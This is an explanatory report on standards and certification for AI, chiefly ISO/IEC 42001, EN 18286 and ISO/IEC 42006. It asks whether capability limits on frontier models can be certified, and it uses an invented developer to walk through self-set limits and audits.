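# Standards and certification for limits on AI capability

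## What a standard, a certificate and a capability limit are

A technical standard is a published document that sets out requirements or methods for people to apply the same way each time. Standards cover screw threads, the strength of bridge steel and the pressure a boiler may hold, and in recent years standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). An independent body can check whether a product or company meets a standard and issue a certificate if it does.

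The AI standards published so far mostly concern how a company runs its work. A capability limit would instead be a level of capability that an AI system must not pass until its developer has met stated conditions. It is unclear whether anyone can write such a limit into a standard and then certify that frontier developers (the companies training models at or near the highest capability yet reached) keep to it. Part of the difficulty is that words like "test", "certificate" and "limit" have narrower meanings in standards work than outside it.

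The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of the standards relevant here. Their members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do the same for Europe.

### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation governs its work, such as who is responsible for what, which risks managers must review and what records they keep. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and still ship a product with a security hole, because the certificate covers the company's procedures.

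Product standards set requirements for the product, such as how thick the wall of a gas cylinder must be. Test-method standards specify how to measure, including the apparatus, the samples and the number of repetitions. They often contain no pass mark, so a product standard refers to the method and sets the pass mark. Competence standards apply to the assessors. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products.

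A shared capability limit would resemble a product standard, and it would need a test method and laboratories competent to run the test. A management-system standard could at most require a company to set its own limit and keep to it.

Assessors of software have reasons to rely on the management-system kind anyway. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which carries a CEN and CENELEC technical report on assessing AI, gives an example from medical software in Europe. Under the older medical-device directives, assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for review, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. The newer regulations dropped that demand, but according to the report, no maker of software devices is known to have chosen a route based on checking the product alone.

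In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) compare conventional software to an engine, which engineers can take apart to check each component against its intended behaviour before checking the combination. They compare most machine-learning systems to a human body. Nobody designed these systems part by part, so assessors have to rely on intensive testing of what they do. Pouget and Zuhdi say this is why so many AI standards concentrate on governance and are vague about technical specifications.

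### Who assesses whom

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. It includes testing and auditing. In testing, someone determines a characteristic by a set procedure and reports it in specified units or against agreed references. In auditing, someone gathers information and judges how far the organisation or product meets requirements fixed beforehand.

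Who carries out an assessment matters as much as what it involves. An assessment is first-party when the provider assesses itself or hires an outside consultant who works under its control. A second party, such as a customer or a regulator that protects consumers, has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A frontier developer that runs dangerous-capability tests on its own model and publishes the scores is therefore doing a first-party assessment, no matter how careful the tests are.

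The resulting statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a third-party statement that an assessor is itself competent and impartial. People outside the trade tend to miss ISO/IEC's caution that such statements convey assurance but are not by themselves legal guarantees. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a statement, for example when the holder no longer meets the requirements.

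The technical report at iTeh Standards sorts these roles into a chain of five levels. At the top is the accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, which works to ISO/IEC 17011. It assesses certification bodies and laboratories against the competence standards already mentioned, for each activity they want to offer. Another layer of rules adapts those general standards to particular subjects, as ISO/IEC 27006-1 does for information security and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management systems. At the bottom are the organisation that wants the certificate and the standard it has to meet.

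Accreditation always covers specific activities. Accreditation to audit AI management systems does not show that a certification body can measure what a model can do. A laboratory could seek accreditation to measure model capabilities, but it would need a defined method in which to show competence.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which distinguishes standards from technical regulations, where compliance is mandatory. The definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) likewise covers only specifications "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard can become binding when, for example, a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature writes it into a law.

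The EU has an arrangement in between, which is the one most likely to matter for AI. The law states duties in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the detail. Representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to accept or refuse the request. If the organisations adopt a standard, the Commission checks it against the law, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a review of substance. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object before or after publication, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

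A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support EU law. Once the Official Journal publishes its reference, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal duties. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it complies. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies this arrangement to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier developers make. *Article 40* of the Act grants the presumption only as far as the standard covers the duty in question.

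That restriction matters for EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. It is still voluntary under ANSI's distinction, but it now has legal weight. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) links that weight to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system from providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The presumption does not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

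Writing standards takes time, even on relatively familiar matters, and can delay the laws that rely on them. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law's recitals attribute the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards.

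### Capability, risk and safeguards

A model's capability is hard to determine because it depends partly on what people do with the model after its initial training. Developers first pretrain a neural network, adjusting its very large number of internal values (its weights) so that it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text and code. Further training makes the model more useful. People or automatic checkers score its answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. People then use prompting, tools and additional training to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. The same weights may fail at a programming task when someone simply asks for the answer, but succeed when the model can run its code and try again.

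Capability, which is what a model can do under a given set of conditions, is different from risk. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that product safety assessors usually rate each possible harm by severity and likelihood, place it on a grid (often three by three or five by five), and compare the result with a policy on which risks are acceptable. Likelihood depends on many things besides the model. A system that finds flaws in software poses little danger to outsiders when it runs on an isolated machine with two trusted users, but much more once anyone can download it, even though its capability is the same.

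Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as security around the weights, monitoring, and limits on use. They mostly leave the capability in place. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them, and someone who steals the weights can try to train the refusals away. That is one reason someone might want to limit capability directly, although the limit would also hold back harmless uses.

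In this report, a capability threshold is a level of capability that triggers a duty, such as stronger security. Developers may continue past it as long as they perform the duty. A capability limit is a level that nobody may pass until stated conditions hold.

Graded duties of the first kind are common in engineering. IEC 61508, the general standard on the safety of electronic systems, assigns a function one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the danger if it fails, and each level requires its own list of measures. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the EU's AI law similarly regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The most capable models carry extra duties.

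If a rule forbids going past some threshold without a particular safeguard, and nobody yet knows how to build that safeguard, the threshold works in practice as a capability limit until someone does.

### The parts of a testable limit

CEN and CENELEC want requirements to be "objectively verifiable", which means that two competent assessors looking at the same product should reach the same verdict. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of the EU's common specifications for tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19. These specifications set how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record, and what result counts as a pass.

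An ordinary engineering limit has the same parts. The table compares a limit on AI capability with the pressure limit on a compressed-air tank rated at 10 bar. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the limit | Air tank | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Pressure inside the tank, above that of the surrounding air | No agreed quantity; people have proposed prediction error, training compute, task length and others |
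| Unit | Bar | None for capability in general |
| Test method | A calibrated gauge at a named point, at a stated temperature | Many tests, with results that shift with elicitation |
| Limit value | 10 bar | None agreed |
| Decision rule | The gauge may be off by 0.1 bar, so any reading above 9.9 fails | None agreed |
| Consequence of failing | A relief valve opens, and the owner takes the tank out of service until an inspector clears it | No common rule |

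The decision rule turns an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail, and it is the part people most often leave out. If *L* is the limit, *x* the reading and *U* the margin of error, a lenient rule passes anything with *x* ≤ *L*. A strict rule passes only *x* ≤ *L* − *U*, so uncertainty counts against the product. For the tank, a reading of 9.95 bar passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one. The difference between the rules is small, and a better gauge would shrink it.

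The gap is wider for a model. Suppose a limit said that a model must solve no more than half of some class of tasks, and a model solves 46 of the 100 randomly drawn tasks a laboratory gives it. The standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 10 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 56%. The model passes under the lenient rule but fails under the strict one, which would require it to solve about 40 tasks or fewer. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, the margin drops to about 3 points and the model passes under both rules.

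Adding more tasks reduces only the sampling error. If the laboratory used a poor prompt or withheld a useful tool, the model's real success rate may be 60%, and a test of a thousand tasks will give a precise but wrong estimate. Weak elicitation of this kind makes a model look less capable, which helps it pass. Testing an air tank doesn't have this problem, because the gauge measures the pressure directly.

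The limit value is also harder to set for AI than for a tank. An engineer can work out from the strength of the steel and the thickness of the wall roughly where the tank would burst, and then set the ten-bar rating well below that. No comparable calculation converts a test score into an amount of harm, so whoever sets the limit for AI has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Standards bodies have been reluctant to make such judgements. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the people writing the European AI standards did not want to set acceptable levels for risks to fundamental rights, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority.

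A capability limit also differs from a pressure limit in when it can be enforced. If the pressure in a tank exceeds its rating, a relief valve opens and the pressure falls. A developer that tests a finished model and finds it over the limit can lock away or delete the weights, but it has already built the model the limit was meant to prevent. A limit on how capable models may become would therefore need tests during training, or a forecast before training that the assessor could trust.

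No published standard appears to set a capability limit of this kind. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to the organisation. Some standards have one or two parts of such a limit. IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines five measurable tiers of transparency for autonomous systems, which provides a scale and a way of placing a system on it. But Pouget and Zuhdi note that the tiers have no link to a risk assessment, so developers get little guidance on which tier a system should reach. The same article cites a review in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre rated eight promising AI standards, all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. That was the position in March 2024, and the catalogue of standards has grown since.

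## The case for certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

Because nobody has agreed on a unit or a test for capability, some people propose certifying the company for now instead. They think a technical limit would go out of date before a committee could finish writing it, because test tasks and the methods for drawing capability out of a model change every few months. Governance requirements go out of date more slowly. Someone has to answer for a dangerous model, someone has to assess its risks before release, and the company has to keep records and fix what goes wrong. These requirements made sense for the AI systems of five years ago and will probably make sense for the next ones, and auditors already know how to check them.

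Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, quotes an industry supporter, Alexandru Voica of the London AI video company Synthesia. He says that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace", and credits standards with giving his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. Bologa counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a proposal to build on the standard would start with some frontier developers already certified.

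Part of the case for certifying the organisation applies however fast AI changes, because a company has to keep a capability limit no matter who sets it. To do that, it needs people who run the tests on time, a record of the results, and a manager with the authority to halt a training run. Without those, it could break a limit and not notice.

### From quality to security to AI

ISO 9001, the quality standard, first appeared in 1987. A manufacturer that uses it writes down its procedures, checks that its staff follow them, and looks for the cause when something goes wrong. This gives some assurance to a buyer who cannot inspect every item. More than one million organisations use the standard, according to ISO (2026), which published the sixth edition on 16 September.

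ISO/IEC 27001 applied the same approach to information security in 2005. Under the standard, a company identifies its risks and chooses measures, called controls, to address them. It then checks these controls against a reference list in an annex, in case it has missed any.

ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023 and kept nearly all of this. The published text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), uses the "harmonized structure" common to ISO's management-system standards, with identical clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions. (This is unrelated to harmonised standards in EU law.) A company that already runs a security management system can therefore extend it to AI without building a second one. The annex of controls also comes from the security standard.

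The additions mostly concern people outside the company. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to consider, in a separate impact assessment, what its AI might do to individuals and societies. According to the standard's introduction, AI needs special treatment partly because people cannot always explain an automatic decision, and because a system that goes on learning changes its behaviour while in use. The standard also includes guidance on putting the controls into practice, which is about twice as long as the clauses an auditor checks.

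The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A hospital that buys scheduling software and a company that trains frontier models work from the same text. It can be this broad because, by design, it omits specific guidance on how to run processes such as risk management and leaves organisations to combine other standards with their own experience.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The auditable requirements begin at clause 4. The organisation must identify the issues that affect its AI work, such as laws, contracts and competitors, and determine whether it builds, sells or uses AI systems, or does all three. It must also list the parties with an interest in its work and decide which of their requirements it will address. Then it must decide what the management system will cover.

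An organisation can put only part of itself inside the boundary, in which case "top management" means whoever runs that part. CEPA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. A frontier developer could in principle include the service it sells and leave out the team training its next model. It would have to record the boundary and consider its interested parties when drawing it, but the standard does not require it to include training.

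Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The organisation shows the policy to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves room for judgement.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what matters for a capability limit. It covers risk criteria, risk assessment, risk treatment, impact assessment, objectives and the handling of changes.

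Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to provide resources, make sure that people are competent and keep evidence of it, tell employees about the AI policy, and plan internal and external communications, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out the assessments and treatments it designed under clause 6 and documents the results. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) also places incident response under clause 8, which means having a procedure ready for when an AI system fails.

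Under Clause 9, the organisation monitors and measures, audits itself, and puts the findings before its managers for review. Clause 10 covers the correction of nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement. A corrective action has to remove the cause so that the failure does not recur. If a chatbot gives out someone's medical details, for example, the organisation has to find out how the details got into the conversation rather than just delete it.

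After clause 10, the organisation returns to planning and repeats the cycle for as long as it wants to keep its certificate. No clause limits how capable an AI system may be or sets a minimum for how well it must work.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10, according to guides from the compliance firms Konfirmity and RiskProfs and from the Cloud Security Alliance. The controls cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Under a typical control, the organisation defines and allocates roles for its AI work.

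Konfirmity warns that teams often treat Annex A as a checklist, when it works more like a catalogue. The organisation starts from its own risk assessment and decides how to treat each risk. It determines the controls it needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and adds others if the annex falls short. It then writes a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

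An organisation can leave out a control and still conform if it gives a reason, for example that its risk assessment did not find the control necessary. It can also exclude a whole control objective for a particular AI system. The designated managers then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The Cloud Security Alliance says that auditors check whether the organisation chose controls that suit its risks and justified the exclusions. An auditor can reject a bad reason, but the reason is usually based on the risk assessment, which uses criteria that the organisation wrote itself.

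### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks, but gives no values for those criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to two guidance documents on how much risk an organisation is willing to take, and a note leaves it to the organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context.

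The definition of risk is also broader than the everyday one. Risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The organisation sets its own AI objectives and looks for risks that help or hinder them. A developer that aims to build the world's most capable model would have good reason to list falling behind a competitor as a risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets firmer requirements for how to carry out the assessment. The organisation must design its process so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". It must analyse the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where applicable, determine the level of each risk, and compare that level with its criteria.

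The AI system impact assessment covers only how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For a model that is good at finding flaws in software, foreseeable misuse would surely include breaking into computer systems. The organisation uses the findings in its risk assessment.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, explains when in a system's life to carry out an impact assessment, how to do it and how to document it. BSI (2025), the British standards body, calls it a companion to ISO/IEC 42001. It contains only guidance, so an auditor cannot fail a company for departing from it. An assessment may well reveal a danger that the developer had overlooked, but the developer still decides what level of danger is too much.

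### A developer that limits itself

Suppose a developer, Ostler, writes into its risk criteria that it will not build any model above level X. It defines X as solving 50% of a private set of 200 tasks that each involve finding and exploiting a software flaw. Ostler wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has included its training work in the scope of the management system.

Ostler's top management now has to assign responsibilities, which in practice means naming the people who run the test and the person who can stop a training run. The company documents how it assesses risk. Repeated assessments have to be comparable, so it cannot give one model ten attempts at each task and the next model one, then treat the scores as equivalent. It also has to be able to defend the test as a valid measure of the risk.

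Ostler still chooses the tasks, the prompts, the tools and the decision rule. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a score of 48% would pass under a lenient rule and fail under a strict one. The standard does not recommend one rule over the other.

Ostler then chooses its controls. It will test the model at four points during training, secure the weights, and halt the run if a score passes X. It compares these controls with Annex A, writes its statement of applicability, and has the designated managers accept the remaining risk. It also assesses how a model scoring just below X could affect people outside the company, including through misuse.

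At the third test the model scores 61%, well outside the margin of error. Ostler records the result, compares it with the criteria and finds the risk unacceptable, so its own procedure requires a halt. Suppose the engineers carry on over a weekend because nobody on duty has the authority to stop them. Ostler has then failed to meet its own requirement, which is a nonconformity. It has to find the cause and deal with it, perhaps by giving the duty engineer the power to halt a run. A later internal audit should check that the change worked, and managers should discuss the case when they review the system.

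So far the process has worked as its supporters hope. A company with a written limit discovered that it had exceeded that limit, and fixed the weakness that had let the run continue.

At the review, however, the managers could decide that X was too low. They might argue that competitors have exceeded it and that Ostler's security has improved since they chose the figure. They would then raise X to 75%, record their reasons, update the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and accept the larger remaining risk. The model that scored 61% would now be within the limit. As long as Ostler plans and documents the change, no clause appears to prevent it.

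No clause required Ostler to start at 50% either. It could have chosen 10% or 95%, or written criteria that did not mention capability. An auditor could object if the criteria ignored harm to the public, since the assessment has to cover consequences for individuals and societies. But the standard sets no figure against which an auditor could check Ostler's, so three developers with limits of 10%, 75% and 95% could all hold the same certificate.

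The only firm constraint comes from outside Ostler. Its policy commits it to meeting applicable requirements, including the law. If a legislature fixed X at 50%, Ostler's managers could no longer raise it at a review, and the same testing and halting procedures would enforce the legislature's limit. Without such a law, Ostler is in a similar position to developers that publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards.

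### The European standard for high-risk systems

The law supplies the criteria for the EU's quality management standard for AI. The standard circulated for comment in October 2025 as prEN 18286 and is now EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert traces its legal force to Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286* why the EU did not simply use ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 of the AI Act lists what the quality system of a provider of high-risk AI must contain, and the existing standards do not match that list. All three authors work for BSI, which sells certification, so they have an interest in finding gaps that companies need help to fill, but the gaps they list are specific enough to check.

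| What Article 17 calls for | In ISO/IEC 42001 | In EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | No counterpart | A documented compliance strategy |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements at the level of process, with selectable controls | Requirements and checkpoints for each system |
| Data management | Selectable controls in Annex A | Data management procedures |
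| Monitoring of systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance | Monitoring of the systems on the market |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | No counterpart | A reporting procedure |
| Communication with authorities and official assessors | No counterpart | A communication procedure |

Naderi and colleagues find a large overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, EN 18286, in the clauses on leadership, planning and support, so a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already has much of the system EN 18286 requires. The clauses that differ follow a product through its life, and the researchers compare them to the quality standard for medical devices. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation governs AI in general, while EN 18286 requires the provider to define a set of AI systems and produce evidence for each one.

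The definitions differ as well. In ISO 9001's vocabulary, quality depends on the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The October 2025 draft at iTeh Standards defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a missed business opportunity no longer counts as a risk. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

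For each of the Act's essential requirements, the draft lets providers choose a harmonised standard, specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard, or their own technical solution. In its example, a maker of fall detectors develops its own solution after a thorough risk assessment. The company can choose how to meet the requirement, but it cannot decide that the requirement does not matter to it. Ostler could decide roughly that about X.

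None of this sets a capability limit. The essential requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The accuracy and robustness requirements set a minimum for performance, and a very capable system could meet all of the requirements.

The standard also fits frontier developers badly, because their general-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. Naderi and colleagues went through the standard clause by clause for providers without high-risk systems. They judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of it and could apply another 37% after reinterpretation, but that the remaining 16%, the regulatory core, loses its content. They warn that if such a provider sought a certificate without declaring what it was measuring itself against, the certified quality would shrink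 "toward an empty statement".

EN 18286 is still an encouraging precedent for supporters of certifying organisations, because it shows that a management-system standard can include requirements set outside the company. It also adds to the cost. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for recognition around the world and EN 18286 for the legal presumption. It doubts that small vendors can easily pay for the consultants and auditors.

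### Whether process constrains outcome

The main objection is that a company can follow a good process and still get a bad result. Bologa accepts this for ordinary failings, acknowledging that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. ISO/IEC 42001 itself states in a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

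The objection is more serious for capability than for accuracy or bias. A company generally wants fewer wrong answers, so a process that helps it pursue its own objectives will tend to reduce them. But a frontier developer usually wants more capability, so a well-run management system could help it increase capability faster and keep better records of the work.

Supporters can reply that manufacturing has always divided the work this way, with a product standard that sets the figure and a quality system that makes it more likely that every item meets it. They can argue that regulators should therefore certify organisations now and add a capability limit once somebody knows how to write one. The Ostler example partly supports this, since its test schedule and its power to halt a run would work just as well for a limit set by law. But supporters who argue this also concede that certifying the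 organisation does not replace a capability limit. If nobody can write a technical limit yet, the developer continues to set X in the meantime.

Another reply is that even a self-set limit restrains a company once it is in writing. Ostler's managers had to record why they raised X, and somebody had to approve the extra risk. People are more careful when they know an auditor will read their reasons. This seems right, but the effect would be stronger if the public could read those reasons too. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to share its policy and its controls only "as appropriate", and the clause on risk criteria does not require publication. Customers might see that Ostler had kept its certificate but never learn that the limit had risen from 50% to 75%. A regulator or a large customer could prevent this by insisting on publication.

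There is little evidence yet on whether certification changes what developers do. The standard is less than three years old, and Bologa argues for it on the grounds that certificates reassure nervous corporate customers, which is different from preventing harm. A certified developer would plausibly notice sooner that it had crossed its own limit, but there is much less reason to expect it to choose a lower limit.

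## How an AI management system is audited and certified

Suppose Ostler, the invented developer that set its own limit at X, applies for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has written the documents, and outside auditors will check whether its staff follow them.

The certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, and most of the steps below come from that standard's 2015 edition. The body also has to meet the AI-specific requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

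### Application and scope

Ostler first chooses a certification body, probably an accredited one, since its customers are likely to ask about accreditation. Schellman, an American audit firm, says it was the first body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). BSI (2026) announced in March that it held accreditation from ANAB and from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

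Ostler pays the body that audits it, so the rules try to keep that body independent. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management, or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, whatever those audits are called. They may teach a public course from general material, and during an audit they may point out a weakness without recommending a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell Ostler that nobody on the weekend shift can halt a training run, but could not recommend how to reorganise the shift.

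The draft also requires insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to the clients' turnover, so having a frontier developer as a client could greatly increase the amount required. According to a note, the cover is for breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not for product liability. It is therefore not meant to pay for damage done by Ostler's model.

In its application, Ostler describes the activities, sites and people it wants the certificate to cover. The certification body then decides whether it has anyone competent to do the audit. Under the final draft, it must define how much knowledge it expects from application reviewers, auditors, and those who review the audit reports and decide on certification. All of them need some knowledge of AI management standards, the relevant law, and AI methods and tools. The audit team also needs to know the client's "technical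 area", which combines a field of AI, such as image recognition or language processing, with an application, such as fraud detection or healthcare. A group may cover these subjects between them.

For Ostler, the certification body would presumably look for someone who knows language models and someone who knows software security. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to the newness of the certification market. The certification body still decides how deep their knowledge must be, and an accreditation body checks whether that decision is sensible.

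### How long the auditors stay

ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, which stops certification bodies from competing by offering shorter audits. The calculation starts from the number of people who work on AI within the scope. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, attributes the following figures to ISO/IEC 42006. An "AI producer" designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems.

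| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 auditor days | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba advises companies to count contractors and part-time staff as full-time equivalents, based on the hours they work on AI. If Ostler has 150 full-time equivalents and several roles, the estimated audit time is 17.5 auditor days, or roughly six working days for a team of three.

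Headcount is a reasonable starting point for estimating how long an audit of procedures will take, because auditors spend much of their time talking to people and reading what they wrote, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model could be. An organization of twenty people with several roles starts from 9.5 audit days whether it trains a frontier model on a very large computing cluster or builds a tool for scheduling nurses. Certification bodies can adjust the estimate for factors such as complexity, but even doubling it would give the auditors 19 days.

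### Stage 1 and stage 2

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read Ostler's AI policy, risk criteria, risk assessment and statement of applicability, along with the results of its internal audit and management review. They check whether the system is complete enough to be worth auditing how it works in practice, and they warn Ostler about gaps that could count against it later. If Ostler has never carried out an internal audit, for instance, it will need to do so before stage 2.

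In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and sample the records. They might pick two training runs and ask for the results of the four tests that Ostler's procedure requires during each run, then compare the dates with the schedule. They might also ask the engineer on duty what she would do if a model scored 61%, and whether her account has permission to stop the run.

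Auditors check only a sample of the records, so they can miss problems. Suppose Ostler skipped its tests in one of ten training runs, and the auditors examine three of the ten at random. They have a 70% chance of missing the run without tests.

Auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. A single test report without a signature would probably be minor. Letting a run continue past the limit, as Ostler's engineers did one weekend, looks major, since the purpose of the whole procedure is to halt runs.

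Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that Ostler has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it can accept a plan to correct it. If the body cannot verify the corrections to major nonconformities within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The auditors recommend an outcome, but people at the certification body who took no part in the audit make the decision. They can ask why the auditors accepted a weak explanation.

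If the decision is favourable, Ostler receives a certificate that names the organisation, the standard, the dates and the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a clause on certificates for AI management systems and a template that certification bodies don't have to follow. The scope is the part to read first, because it shows which parts of the company the auditors examined. On an information-security certificate for Google, for example, EY CertifyPoint (2024) limited the certification to the assets, services and locations described at the back, and tied it to a statement of applicability with a particular date. Someone who sees only the first page, or a badge on a website, would not see those limits.

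### Keeping and losing the certificate

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits are shorter and need not cover the whole system. Auditors review internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, and what the company did about earlier nonconformities. Before the three years run out, they carry out a recertification audit, reviewing the whole system and how it performed over the period.

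If Ostler raised X from 50% to 75% between visits, the auditors should find the change at the next surveillance audit. They would check who approved it and whether the risk assessment supported it, but not whether 75% was too high.

A certification body can suspend a certificate when the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or when the client refuses a surveillance audit. Suspensions usually last no more than six months. If the client hasn't resolved the problem by then, the body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the failing part. Ostler could lose certification for its training work but keep it for its chat service.

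Neither outcome would stop Ostler from training models, though it might lose customers who require the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. They do not have to publish the audit report.

### The certificates that developers hold

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The announcement mentions policies for designing and deploying AI, testing and monitoring, information for users, and assigned responsibilities. It does not state the certificate's scope, but refers readers to the certificate itself on the company's trust site.

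Google and Amazon describe their certificates' coverage by product. Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and its *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 covering Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

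These lists cover what customers use. They do not show whether auditors also examined the teams that train the next model, where a capability limit would have to work. The three companies obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so their initial audits took place without the finished rules on auditors' AI competence and audit time.

It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA says it does, but OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists four ISO/IEC standards on security and privacy, not including ISO/IEC 42001. Two third-party websites that track such certificates also differ. Efros reports that OpenAI had none as of May 2026, while StackPosture lists one with a check dated 10 June. Both could be right if the certificate was issued between those dates, but a copy of it would be better evidence than either website.

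### What the certificate shows about a model

A customer can conclude from a valid certificate that an outside body examined a defined part of the company and found that its management system met the standard. The customer can also expect the body to return for further audits. If the scope of Ostler's certificate includes training, the customer has some reason to believe that Ostler runs its tests and that somebody can halt a training run.

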